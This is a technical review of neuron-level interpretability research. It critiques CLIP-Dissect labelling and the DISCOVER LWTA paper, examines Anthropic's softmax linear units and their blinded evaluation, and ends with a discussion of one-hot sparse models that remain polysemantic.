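A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the intersection over union of its highly active region and the concept's region exceeds 0.04, a lenient threshold. If a unit is highly active on 100 pixels, the concept covers 200, and 12 pixels overlap, the score is 12/288, or about 0.042. The unit passes even though 88% of its active region lies outside the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units pass even in ResNet, which Bau and colleagues rated the most interpretable network, and that a match doesn't show that the network uses the unit for that concept.

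Still, ordinary vision networks have some nameable units. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues concluded that single units are significantly easier to interpret than random combinations of units. LWTA therefore has to improve on units that already have some meaning.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for marked pixels, and Panousis and Chatzis adopted their method. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into vectors. OpenAI trained the pair on captioned images so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors. The method has three steps:

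1. Choose a set of probe images and a list of candidate descriptions. CLIP turns them all into vectors, and the similarity between each image and each description goes into a matrix, with one row per image and one column per description.
2. Run the probe images through the network under study and record each neuron's activation on every image. This gives one list of numbers per neuron, as long as a column of the matrix.
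3. Compare the neuron's list with every column. The description with the most similar column becomes the neuron's label.

Here is an invented example with three images and three descriptions:

| Probe image | "white" | "dog" | "vehicle" | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dog | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 9 |
| Egret | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 7 |
| Red bus | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |

Cosine similarity is one way to compare two lists. It is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular as vectors. The neuron's list has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with "white", 0.90 with "dog" and 0.49 with "vehicle", so the neuron gets the label "white".

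Panousis and Chatzis recorded the transformers' activations only at the class token. This is adequate for the last MLP layer, because the classifier uses only that token. In earlier layers, every patch has its own winners, which can affect the class token in later layers.

### What the label depends on

Cosine similarity works poorly in practice, because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. On neurons with a known correct label, Oikarinen and Weng found that it chose that label only 10% of the time on average. A measure they call SoftWPMI chose it 77% of the time, and Panousis and Chatzis used it for most of their results. The score of a description t is

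Σ_i log(1 + m_i (p(t|x_i) − 1)) − log p(t)

Here p(t|x_i) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the description for image x_i, and m_i is the degree to which that image counts as one of the neuron's examples. In Oikarinen and Weng's settings, m_i is 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most, falls steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. A description loses about 6.2 points if it doesn't fit the first image at all, and about 3.5 if it doesn't fit the hundredth at all. The last term, log p(t), measures how well the description fits the examples of the layer's neurons in general. Subtracting it penalises a description such as "animal" that would suit nearly any neuron in the layer.

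An image with m_i = 0 adds log 1 = 0, so a unit's label depends on only 100 images. The ImageNet validation set contains 50,000 images. In a block of 16, a unit wins on about 3,125 of them on average, and about 3,000 of those wins don't affect its label.

Labelling each unit from its top 100 images limits what the method can show about competition. Most of the zeros a unit outputs when it loses fall outside those images and don't affect its label. A loss affects the label only if the unit responded strongly and a neighbour still won. If LWTA units do get better labels, the main cause must be that training gave them different weights. The labels also can't show that a unit is monosemantic, because they leave out images on which the unit won with a weaker response.

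Oikarinen and Weng found evidence of this problem in two ordinary ResNets. They took the neurons that their method rated most interpretable and sampled images from different parts of each neuron's range. Descriptions tended to match images in the top 0.1% well, but images from the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different things, only slightly related to the description. Part of the reason is that the probe set contains few images of any narrow concept. But an LWTA unit in a block of 16 wins on 6.25% of images on average, so its active range extends beyond the top 5%, where those descriptions already matched poorly. Panousis and Chatzis did not repeat the check on LWTA units.

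The method also gives every neuron a label, even when no good one exists. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies the method to vision transformers, discards labels with low scores for this reason. Oikarinen and Weng used human ratings to set a cutoff and estimated that 20 to 30% of neurons in their two ResNets had no simple description. *DISCOVER* does not report the share of neurons above such a cutoff in dense and LWTA networks, though that comparison would have been informative. *CoSy* (2024) notes a related limitation of Network Dissection, which can associate a neuron only with individual concepts.

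*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) independently checked CLIP-Dissect labels on hidden neurons and confirmed the labels of only eight neurons. It compared how often each neuron reached at least 80% of its maximum activation on images that matched its label and on other images. One neuron labeled "bathroom" did so on 2% of the matching images and 32% of the others, while another with the same label did so on 93% and 44%. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes naming methods in general as useful empirical tools that lack a principled theoretical foundation.

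### Comparing descriptions with class names

The main quantitative evidence that competition improves descriptions comes from the last MLP layer of DeiT-Tiny. Panousis and Chatzis encoded neurons' descriptions and ImageNet class names with CLIP's text encoder and measured the cosine similarity between them, both for a dense network and for one with blocks of 16.

The table gives their results with the ImageNet validation set as probe images. The last column shows Oikarinen and Weng's results for the final layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same images and lists.

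| Candidate descriptions | DeiT-Tiny, dense | DeiT-Tiny, U = 16 | ResNet-50, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts | 0.6250 | 0.6460 | 0.7393 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.6226 | 0.6650 | 0.7456 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.6187 | 0.6553 | 0.7661 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.6128 | 0.6455 | 0.7900 |
| ImageNet class names | 0.5850 | 0.5854 | 0.9902 |

The LWTA network scored higher than the dense one in every row. It also scored higher with three other sets of probe images, and with a second text encoder throughout. Panousis and Chatzis also tried a similarity function based on cubed activations, but only on the LWTA network. With that function, the LWTA network scored below the dense network's SoftWPMI score in 3 of 16 comparisons, so their statement that it did better "consistently" with both functions is too strong.

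A more serious problem is that hidden neurons don't have class names. Oikarinen and Weng designed this measure for a network's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class and the class name is the correct description. DeiT-Tiny's last MLP layer has 768 neurons while ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Panousis and Chatzis don't explain how they decided which name to compare with which neuron. The published code for *CLIP-Dissect* compares the first description with the first class name, the second with the second, and so on. That makes sense in the final layer, but in a hidden layer it would pair neurons with arbitrary classes.

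The similarity scores are another reason for doubt. In the ResNet's final layer, similarity rises as the list of candidates grows, and jumps to 0.99 when the list contains the correct answers. In DeiT-Tiny's hidden layer, similarity is lowest when the candidates are the class names. If the descriptions were approaching a correct class name, supplying the exact names should have raised the similarity. With those names as candidates, the gap between the dense and LWTA networks shrinks to 0.0004.

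So it isn't clear what the gains of 0.02 to 0.04 in the other rows mean. They might reflect a change in the style of the descriptions. ImageNet has many animal classes, for example, and a network whose neurons received more animal words might score higher on average even if each word were wrong for its neuron. A comparison with randomly shuffled descriptions would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one. The gains also all come from the same two networks, so they can't show how much two dense networks would differ from each other. Those two networks differed in their training images as well as their activation functions.

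A class name would be a poor standard for a hidden neuron even if the pairing were sensible. A neuron that responds only to white fur is monosemantic, and "white fur" describes it perfectly, but no class has that name. If another neuron responds most strongly to Samoyed dogs and more weakly to fire engines, the label "Samoyed" would match a class exactly but hide the second meaning. Judging neurons by class names favors those that resemble the network's outputs, but much of what hidden layers do is detect features that many classes share.

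Oikarinen and Weng tried a more suitable test on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. For each image, they found the neuron that contributed most to the predicted class, measured as its activation times its outgoing weight, and guessed the class from that neuron's description alone. The guess matched the network's prediction for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect descriptions and 3.4% with Network Dissection descriptions. They expected low figures because the neuron with the largest contribution often has a role quite different from the class. The test still connects a description with what the neuron does in the network, and one could run it on matched dense and LWTA networks.

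### Label accuracy in the classification layer

Panousis and Chatzis also counted how many neurons received exactly the right class name. This is possible only in the classification layer, where each neuron corresponds to a known class. The candidate descriptions were the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and the probe images came from four sources.

| Probe images | ResNet-50, dense | DeiT-Tiny, dense | DeiT-Tiny, U = 8 | DeiT-Tiny, U = 16 | DeiT-Small, U = 2 | DeiT-Small, U = 12 |
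|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% | 53.0% | 53.1% | 50.8% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| Broden | 70.5% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet | 95.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| ImageNet and Broden | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Average as printed | 76.78% | 78.00% | 78.05% | 78.30% | 78.70% | 78.65% |

The classification layer has no LWTA blocks, and training pushes each of its neurons to respond most to images of one class, whatever happens in the layers below. Oikarinen and Weng used the measure to compare naming methods on the same network, which is sensible because the correct answers are fixed and only the method varies. Using it to compare networks reveals little about their hidden neurons.

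Even taken at face value, the table shows no clear benefit from competition. Panousis and Chatzis highlight gains on CIFAR-100 of about 7 points for DeiT-Tiny with blocks of eight and 10 points for DeiT-Small with blocks of 12, but both gains are relative to ResNet-50, a different design. Compared with the dense DeiT-Tiny, which scores 53.0%, blocks of eight add 0.1 points, or one neuron out of 1,000. With Broden images, the same LWTA network has 14 fewer correctly named neurons than the dense one. The table has no dense entry for DeiT-Small, so it doesn't show how much of that network's score is due to competition and how much to the larger transformer.

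Two of the printed averages are also wrong. The four figures for DeiT-Tiny with blocks of 16 average 77.25%, not 78.30%, which puts this network below its dense baseline of 78.00%. The correct average for DeiT-Small with blocks of two is about 78.5%. The paper's conclusion that LWTA networks do better on average in every configuration is therefore wrong.

The scores on CIFAR-100 depend especially heavily on CLIP because the set contains no pictures of dogs or birds, while many ImageNet classes are dog breeds and bird species. Oikarinen and Weng were surprised that their method still named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons in a ResNet-50. CLIP must have inferred the breed from the other pictures that activated the neuron.

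### Counting active neurons

The strongest case for *DISCOVER* is that LWTA leaves fewer neurons to examine. In the last MLP layer of DeiT-Tiny, blocks of 16 leave exactly 48 of 768 neurons active. Panousis and Chatzis report that 98% of neurons in the dense network are active on an average image from the ImageNet validation set. In the example they examine most closely, 757 of 768 are active.

That figure is high largely because of the shape of GELU. As the response falls below zero, the output drops to a minimum of about −0.17 at a response of about −0.75, then rises back towards zero, reaching about −0.004 at a response of −3. Panousis and Chatzis don't give their threshold for calling a neuron active, but a count of 98% suggests that almost any nonzero output qualified. The 11 inactive neurons in the example may have had responses so negative that the computer rounded their outputs to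 zero.

The example lists six of the dense network's weakest "active" neurons, all with an activation of −0.17. The paper describes them as having the lowest magnitude, but −0.17 is GELU's minimum output, and many other neurons must have had outputs closer to zero. ReLU would have set these six activations to exactly zero. The count therefore includes neurons that GELU has largely suppressed because the input opposes their weights.

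Hundreds of these small outputs, at −0.1 each, could together noticeably shift the next layer, and a complete account of the layer's output would have to include them. But treating each one as a concept that the network has detected in the image is misleading.

A ReLU network would be a better comparison. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) trained one with no built-in competition, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16. On average, only 6.3% of the neurons in its MLP layers were active, almost exactly the share that LWTA produces with blocks of 16. Switching from GELU to ReLU lowered its accuracy from 47.78% to 47.58% on ImageNet-21k, a version of the dataset with about 21,000 classes.

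The match is only rough evidence about DeiT-Tiny, because ViT-B/16 is much larger and Li and colleagues found that larger transformers are sparser. They also found that the last few layers tend to be denser than the middle ones, and the count in *DISCOVER* is for the last layer. A ReLU version of DeiT-Tiny might well have more than 48 active neurons in that layer, but it would be very unlikely to have 757.

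This kind of sparsity also doesn't imply that the neurons have detected anything meaningful. When Li and colleagues trained the transformer on images with random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active.

LWTA guarantees a fixed number of winners, so an investigator knows in advance that each pass will leave 48 neurons to examine. It lowers accuracy by about one point, but the fixed number is a real practical advantage over a GELU network, in which nearly every neuron contributes something. However, the network's prediction averages four random draws. If a block has a different winner on another draw, more than 48 neurons will have contributed to the final answer.

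A dense network can also yield a short list of neurons if the investigator ignores weak activations. In the example, the dense network's strongest activation is 3.06 and its seventh strongest is 0.71, or 23% of the maximum. With blocks of 16, the corresponding activations are 11.6 and 5.96, or 51%. The dense activations fall off faster both here and in another example in the paper. Two images can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that counting every nonzero output exaggerates how many dense neurons an investigator would need to examine. A more useful measure would have been how many neurons in each network account for, say, 90% of the layer's effect on the prediction.

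### Descriptions of the winners

Panousis and Chatzis illustrate the benefit with a randomly chosen image, apparently of a white animal. They list the descriptions of the neurons with the strongest activations in each network:

| Rank | Dense DeiT-Tiny | DeiT-Tiny, U = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | white fur under tail (3.06) | fluffy/white appearance (11.6) |
| 2 | red/orange beak & legs (2.53) | large/fluffy white dog (9.89) |
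| 3 | white plumage (2.19) | large/fluffy white dog (7.71) |
| 4 | black coat/tan markings (2.14) | egret (7.37) |
| 5 | large/fluffy white dog (1.46) | white/cream coloured coat (7.07) |
| 6 | reddish/brown fur (1.03) | blue/gray body (6.87) |
| 7 | shaggy/gray coat (0.71) | white plumage (5.96) |

The LWTA list looks better. Most of its entries involve something white, while the dense list includes three that Panousis and Chatzis call irrelevant or contradictory: the red or orange beak, the black coat and the reddish fur. But "egret" and "blue/gray body" hardly match a white dog any better. With blocks of eight, the second strongest winner is "a cucumber plant" and the seventh is "cabbage-like leaves".

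Further down the lists, the descriptions become stranger. The weak winners with blocks of 16 include "bandage", with an activation of 0.68, and "egg-laying mammal", with 0.37. With blocks of eight, they include "product displays" and "a bus driver". We can expect such entries from forced winners, and an investigator could reasonably ignore them because their activations are so small. But the list then depends on a cutoff for weak activations, as it would in a dense network, and the number of winners no longer determines how many neurons deserve attention.

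The advantage disappears in another example from the paper's supplement, an image evidently of a sea turtle. In the dense DeiT-Tiny, the strongest neurons are described as "a coast", "hard/shiny exoskeleton", "sea turtle" and "large/red crab". For DeiT-Small with blocks of 12, the list starts with "sea turtle", "cygnet", "large/elephant animal" and "hard shell covered in spines", and includes "python" and "doberman" further down. The dense list seems at least as relevant, even though it comes from the smaller network.

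The same example shows how much a label can depend on the similarity function. The supplement gives a second set of labels for DeiT-Small, from a function that compares the order of images in the neuron's top 5% instead of using only the top 100. The neurons can be matched across the two lists because their activations are identical. The new labels make much more sense for a turtle. The "python" neuron becomes "tough/scaly exterior", "doberman" becomes "black/tan coloration" and "large/elephant animal" becomes "dark-colored carapace".

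Some of these pairs might describe the same property at different levels. A neuron that detects scales could be most active on photographs of pythons, in which case it has one coherent meaning and "python" is too narrow a label. Other pairs are harder to reconcile, such as "hard shell covered in spines" and "large/fleshy cap". The most active neuron in DeiT-Tiny with blocks of eight is labeled "Belgian Malinois", a breed of dog, under cosine similarity and "ferret" under SoftWPMI. An odd label can therefore result from the naming method, so it doesn't by itself show that a neuron is polysemantic, and a sensible label is weak evidence that a neuron is monosemantic.

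Panousis and Chatzis also show the images that most activate eight randomly selected neurons in the network with blocks of 16. The neurons' labels include "green", "maroon", "dog", "coyote" and "snorkeling", and the images for each neuron look alike. This is encouraging, especially for a random selection, but there is no matching selection from the dense network. Oikarinen and Weng found neurons with labels such as "green", "red" and "snorkeling" in an ordinary ResNet-50, although they chose the ones with the best scores. They suspect that a similar neuron in another ResNet, which their method labeled "underwater", only detects blue.

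Human ratings could have provided a fairer comparison. Oikarinen and Weng had two people judge the descriptions of 50 random neurons in each of five layers of two ordinary ResNets. A good match scored 1, a partial match 0.5 and a poor match 0, and the average was 0.655. In a larger study with paid online raters, descriptions averaged 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for randomly assigned descriptions. Running either study on dense and LWTA versions of DeiT-Tiny, trained on the same images, would have tested directly whether competition makes neurons easier to name. Because the raters saw only the ten images that activated each neuron most strongly, a test of monosemanticity would also need to include weaker activations. For example, it could test whether a description can be used to predict a neuron's activation on new images, which AutoInterp scores measure for language models.

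There appears to be no published replication of *DISCOVER*, and no follow-up that makes this comparison.

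## Softmax linear units: soft competition across a language model layer

In 2022, a year before *DISCOVER*, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the kind of comparison that *DISCOVER* lacks. They had people judge neurons from matched language models with and without competition, and the judges didn't know which model each neuron came from. The competition came from the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which is gentler than LWTA because it doesn't force any neuron to zero.

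### From GELU to SoLU

SoLU takes the approximate formula for GELU, h × sigmoid(1.7h), and replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of responses in the layer, and the multiplication is neuron by neuron. Neuron i therefore has the activation x_i exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j). Elhage and colleagues illustrate the effect with a layer of four neurons, in round numbers:

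| Responses | Activations after SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |

In the first row, two strong neurons share most of the softmax weight, so the weak ones output almost nothing. In the second, a single strong neuron keeps almost all of its response (3.8). In the third, four equal neurons each keep a quarter of their response.

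The vectors in the last two rows have different lengths, but the contrast between their outputs also holds for vectors of equal length. For example, (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into (½, ½, ½, ½), which has length 1, while its output for the second has length 3.8. A feature spread evenly over n neurons keeps at most 1/n of its size. Training can avoid this shrinkage by giving the feature one neuron with a large response.

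A SoLU layer outputs what a single stochastic LWTA block covering the whole layer would output on average. A unit in such a block wins with its softmax probability and then passes on its response, so its average output is the probability times the response, which is the SoLU formula. SoLU doesn't pick a winner at random, so the same input always gives the same activations. If no neuron responds strongly, each gets a tiny share of the softmax and all the outputs are close to zero, which often can't happen in an LWTA layer.

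This effect is more severe in a real layer than in the four-neuron examples. If all the other neurons in a layer of 3,072 are at 0, a neuron with a response of 4 keeps less than 2% of it, and it needs a response of about 8 to keep half.

### The cost and its repair

Elhage and colleagues found that SoLU on its own made models much worse at predicting text. The models performed like ones 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater in larger models. They point out that the superposition hypothesis predicts this drop, because a network that can't represent extra features through superposition has less information to use.

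They then added a LayerNorm after SoLU, and the loss in performance disappeared. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the result by the list's standard deviation. (It usually also applies a learned scale and shift, which don't matter here.) Models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters now predicted text as well as dense baselines within 5% of their size. The largest matched a baseline 1.01 times its size. Across seven benchmarks, SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, with no overall trend. Training slowed by less than 1%.

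The repair also removes part of the penalty that SoLU was meant to impose. Write Z for the softmax denominator, Σ_j exp(x_j). Then

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Z) = LN(x · exp(x))

The softmax denominator, Z, is the same positive number for every neuron in the layer. Dividing the activations by Z also divides their mean and standard deviation by Z, so Z cancels in the layer normalization that follows. The model therefore makes the same predictions as one with the activation function x · exp(x) and no softmax.

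Z still affects what an investigator sees, because Elhage and colleagues studied activations before the LayerNorm. They chose this point deliberately, but the people judging the neurons therefore saw values that the next layer receives only after normalization.

To see what passes through the activation, suppose a layer has eight neurons, with one feature spread over the first four and another represented by the eighth alone.

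| Features present | Responses | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread feature only | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.18 on the first four, 0 on the rest | 1 on the first four, −1 on the rest |
| Both | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 5) | 0.02 on the first four, 0 on the next three, 4.57 on the last | −0.37 on the first four, −0.38 on the next three, 2.65 on the last |

When only the spread feature is active, SoLU shrinks it to less than a fifth of its size and LayerNorm scales it back up, so the first four neurons end up 2 higher than the others. When the eighth neuron is also strongly active, the spread feature practically disappears, with the first four neurons ending up only 0.01 higher than the next three.

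The neurons still compete after the LayerNorm, because the exponential exaggerates the differences between them and a strong neuron raises the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides all the others. But a feature spread across many neurons is no longer suppressed when no strong feature competes with it. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models therefore have two tiers of features: those with their own neurons, which dominate whenever they are present, and the rest, which are expressed when no strong feature is active.

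The researchers originally added the LayerNorm because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They now believe that at least part of the improvement came from allowing superposition again. They acknowledge that the recovery in performance is only circumstantial evidence for this, because SoLU's outputs in a wide layer are tiny, and a network might well train better once they are rescaled, regardless of which features they represent.

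Models with equal benchmark scores can also differ internally. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used a trained linear map to join the early layers of one model to the late layers of another. The models had three or four layers and used either GELU or SoLU. Feeding a SoLU model's representations into a GELU model always gave worse predictions than the reverse. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, so that they hold less useful information.

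Another possible explanation is that the late layers of a SoLU model are easier to connect to, since joining two copies of the same SoLU model also worked better than joining two copies of the same GELU model. Brown and colleagues also caution that their result might not extend to much larger models.

### The blinded test

Elhage and colleagues tested models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest of which had about 50 billion parameters. At each size, they drew 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from its dense baseline, for a total of 600 across the five sizes. For each neuron, an evaluator saw about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, that strongly activated the neuron at some point. Red shading marked the tokens (words or pieces of words) that activated it, with darker shades for larger activations. The evaluator spent one to two minutes looking for a pattern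 and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. Both "the word *apple*" and "any phrase relating to music" would qualify as rules or categories.

In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 60 neurons per model, a 25-point gap at one size would be fairly convincing, and the same gap at four sizes is very unlikely to be due to chance.

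At 64 layers the share rose only from 33% (20 neurons) to 42% (25 neurons). A difference of five neurons could easily be chance, so the test doesn't establish that SoLU helped the largest model. It also doesn't firmly establish that the benefit shrinks with size, because a sample this small could greatly understate a real gain. Elhage and colleagues offer two possible reasons for a decline. Neurons in a larger model may represent subtler concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or something about training very deep models may weaken SoLU's effect.

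Another 60 neurons came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the baseline and the SoLU model. This suggests that LayerNorm alone supplied part of the gain, but how much is uncertain. With 60 neurons, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, almost enough to reach the baseline's share or the SoLU model's.

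The evaluators were some of the researchers. The forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* notes that there appear to have been only three and calls for a larger repetition. It also quotes a team member saying in a companion video that SoLU models are "just night and day different to look at". If so, the blinding may have been imperfect. SoLU shrinks weak activations, so a snippet from a SoLU model would tend to have less faint shading, and an evaluator who knew this could have guessed the type of model.

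One of the three evaluators rated about 20% of baseline neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable, while the other two rated about 40% and 60%. They later discussed the difference and found that the first evaluator had a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore small activations. Elhage and colleagues say that the benefit of SoLU might therefore be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability, though they hesitate to infer much from this. A less favourable reading is that an evaluator who objects to small activations will prefer a model that shrinks them, even though the LayerNorm in these models can enlarge them again before the next layer uses them.

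### What the neurons seemed to detect

Despite considerable effort, the researchers had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any ordinary language model, but they quickly understood many of that layer's neurons in SoLU models. The ratings don't reflect this difference.

Many neurons in early layers seemed to reassemble words from tokens. One was active on the "ing" in "Trending" when the model had received the word as two tokens. Three others each responded to the word "die" in one language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans) but not to the English word. In the middle layers, one neuron appeared to respond to numbers only when they were counts of people. Late neurons often did the reverse and split words into tokens. One was active on the token "st" and raised the probability of "rag" as the next token, as in "stragglers".

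Elhage and colleagues also saw neurons that seemed to split as models grew. A small model might have one neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters.

These examples are selected, and the researchers say that they wouldn't defend most of their interpretations with high confidence. The best-supported interpretations, such as that of the neuron for base64 text, come from the one-layer model. In that model, a neuron affects the output only by making some tokens more probable and others less so. An investigator can calculate these effects from the weights, and so check an interpretation in a way that doesn't depend on which snippets they read.

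### Features in the weak activations

To look for the second tier of features, Elhage and colleagues took a variety of neurons that seemed interpretable and collected examples from each neuron's whole range of activation, before and after the LayerNorm. After the LayerNorm, many more examples failed to fit a neuron's apparent meaning, especially among the weak activations.

One of the researchers then examined a single neuron more systematically. It responded to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this meaning. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to that meaning after the LayerNorm than before it.

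This evidence is limited because it concerns one neuron, and the person who sorted the examples knew which were which and what the hypothesis predicted. Elhage and colleagues call the experiment informal, but they believe the effect is real because it was so striking.

The algebra gives an independent reason to expect something similar. Suppose a neuron in a layer of 3,072 responds with 6 to one feature and 3 to an unrelated one, while all the other neurons are at 0. Under GELU, the second activation would be half as large as the first. Under SoLU, the activations are about 0.70 and 0.02, so the second is about 36 times smaller, and an evaluator would hardly see its shading. After the LayerNorm, both are about 55, because only one neuron in the layer is active and LayerNorm removes any difference in overall scale. The next layer then receives the same signal for both features. Real layers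 never have only one active neuron, but the example shows how a neuron can look monosemantic to an investigator and remain polysemantic for the rest of the network.

The unrelated activations could be noise that the LayerNorm amplifies, because neither the algebra nor the sorting experiment shows that they carry useful features. One could test this by setting a neuron's weak activations to zero after the LayerNorm and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. The large loss in the models without a LayerNorm suggests that the weak activations matter. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the hidden features are essential to performance and harder to study than in an ordinary model.

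SoLU's developers still regard it as an improvement because it let them understand many more features than before. A commenter on the forum post was far more worried, and considered a model that merely looks interpretable more dangerous than one that obviously isn't. They suspected that researchers would favour methods whose results look clear, even if those methods can't detect important computation elsewhere in the network. SoLU models learned only to predict text, so training didn't reward them for looking interpretable, but researchers chose the design and judged it partly by how its neurons looked.

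### How much of the result survives

Researchers already knew that a neuron's strongest examples can mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, by collecting the sentences that activated each one most. Many neurons showed a clear pattern in one dataset and a different but equally clear pattern in another. For example, one neuron's top sentences in the first dataset suggested that it responded to song titles, but its top sentences from a set of Wikipedia-based questions had nothing to do with song titles. This happened partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

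A new activation function such as SoLU may make only a neuron's strongest activations easier to interpret. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to their paper, saying that the strongest activations are probably a poor guide for architecture experiments that aim at monosemantic models.

The test also gave evaluators few examples in which the supposed pattern was present but the neuron stayed inactive, so a neuron that responded to only some phrases about music could have passed as a detector for all of them.

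The result is narrower than the headline claim. In models of up to 40 layers, a person given two minutes is more likely to find a common theme in the strong activations of a SoLU neuron than in those of an ordinary one. This makes it easier to form a first hypothesis about a neuron, which will often be right when the neuron is strongly active. The test measures the second of the three kinds of interpretability distinguished at the start, coherence at the top of the range. It does not measure the third, monosemanticity over the whole range, and the "left/right" neuron is a reason to doubt that SoLU neurons have it.

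Bricken and colleagues later used a procedure that comes closer to measuring that. By then they had rejected architectural changes as a way to make language models fully monosemantic. They divided the activation range of each neuron or SAE feature into 11 equal bands, and a blinded evaluator scored examples from each band against a single hypothesis for the whole range. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the evaluator couldn't suggest what it represented. The median band of an SAE feature scored 12, and anything above about 8 seemed quite interpretable. Those neurons came from a one-layer ReLU model, so the result isn't direct evidence about SoLU. Scoring SoLU neurons and their dense baselines this way, both before and after the LayerNorm, would be a much better test than the original.

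Some evidence also comes from attempts to predict the activations of SoLU neurons automatically. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) describes each neuron with a graph of the token sequences that activate it. It uses a six-layer SoLU model because the model's neurons were supposed to be easier to interpret. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), these graphs predict activations well for neurons in early layers and gradually less well in later ones. This fits the impression that early SoLU neurons often respond to particular words. It can't show how much SoLU contributed, because early neurons in a dense model might also be easier to predict than late ones.

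### Verdicts from 2024 to 2026

Later authors take quite different lessons from the SoLU paper. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) repeats its main finding, that SoLU increases the share of neurons responding to a single concept without making the model worse. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) applies SoLU to small image networks to reduce interference between features.

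Foote writes that SoLU moved polysemanticity into other neurons and the LayerNorm instead of removing it. Barez and colleagues list this as the method's main limitation.

Both summaries are stronger than the evidence supports. The favourable one omits the weak result at 64 layers and extends a judgment about strong activations to whole neurons. The critical one presents a hypothesis from Elhage and colleagues as a finding, though they supported it with an algebraic argument, a general impression and one carefully sorted neuron. The critical summary still seems closer to the truth, because the cancellation of the softmax denominator follows from the formula, not from anyone's judgment.

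SoLU models are uncommon, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*, and researchers who want interpretable networks have tried stronger constraints. Barez and colleagues argue that constraining one part of a network may leave its incentive to compress features intact, and that this motivates constraining the whole network.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) cites SoLU as an earlier design for interpretability. Gao and colleagues set most of a model's weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The parts of the network needed for simple programming tasks were then about 16 times smaller than in dense models with similar predictive performance. Even so, some concepts remained spread over several neurons that also did other things. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as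 comparable dense ones, whereas SoLU adds almost none.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) object to SoLU's soft competition. They argue that shrinking a neuron's activations can hide the fact that it responds to several features, and that SoLU does not guarantee that it responds to only one. Their model uses TopK in each MLP layer, which sets the losing activations to exactly zero, so no later operation can scale them back up.

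## Models with one active neuron: why sparse neurons can stay polysemantic

The most extreme form of TopK keeps only one neuron active in a layer. No feature can then be represented by a combination of neurons, so if competition could make neurons monosemantic, it should do so here. Researchers at Anthropic trained models of this kind and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al.) briefly reports this result and argues for expecting the same in language models generally.

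### What the researchers published

Bricken and colleagues expected a model without superposition to predict text much worse but to have clean neurons, which would still make it valuable for research. They tried several times to train models with sparse activations, going as far as "1-hot" activations, where one neuron is active at a time. A layer of n neurons then has only n patterns of activity, so if there are more than n features, they can't each have their own pattern. The 1-hot activations eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

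The published account of these experiments is only a few sentences long and gives no model size, interpretability score, plot, or example of a neuron and its several meanings. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Brian Chen produced models whose neurons "typically activated in isolation" and showed that these neurons were still polysemantic. The word "typically" leaves open whether some of the evidence came from models that occasionally had two or more active neurons. The account also doesn't compare the neurons with those in a dense baseline, so they could have been much easier to interpret than ordinary ones and still have fallen short of what the researchers wanted.

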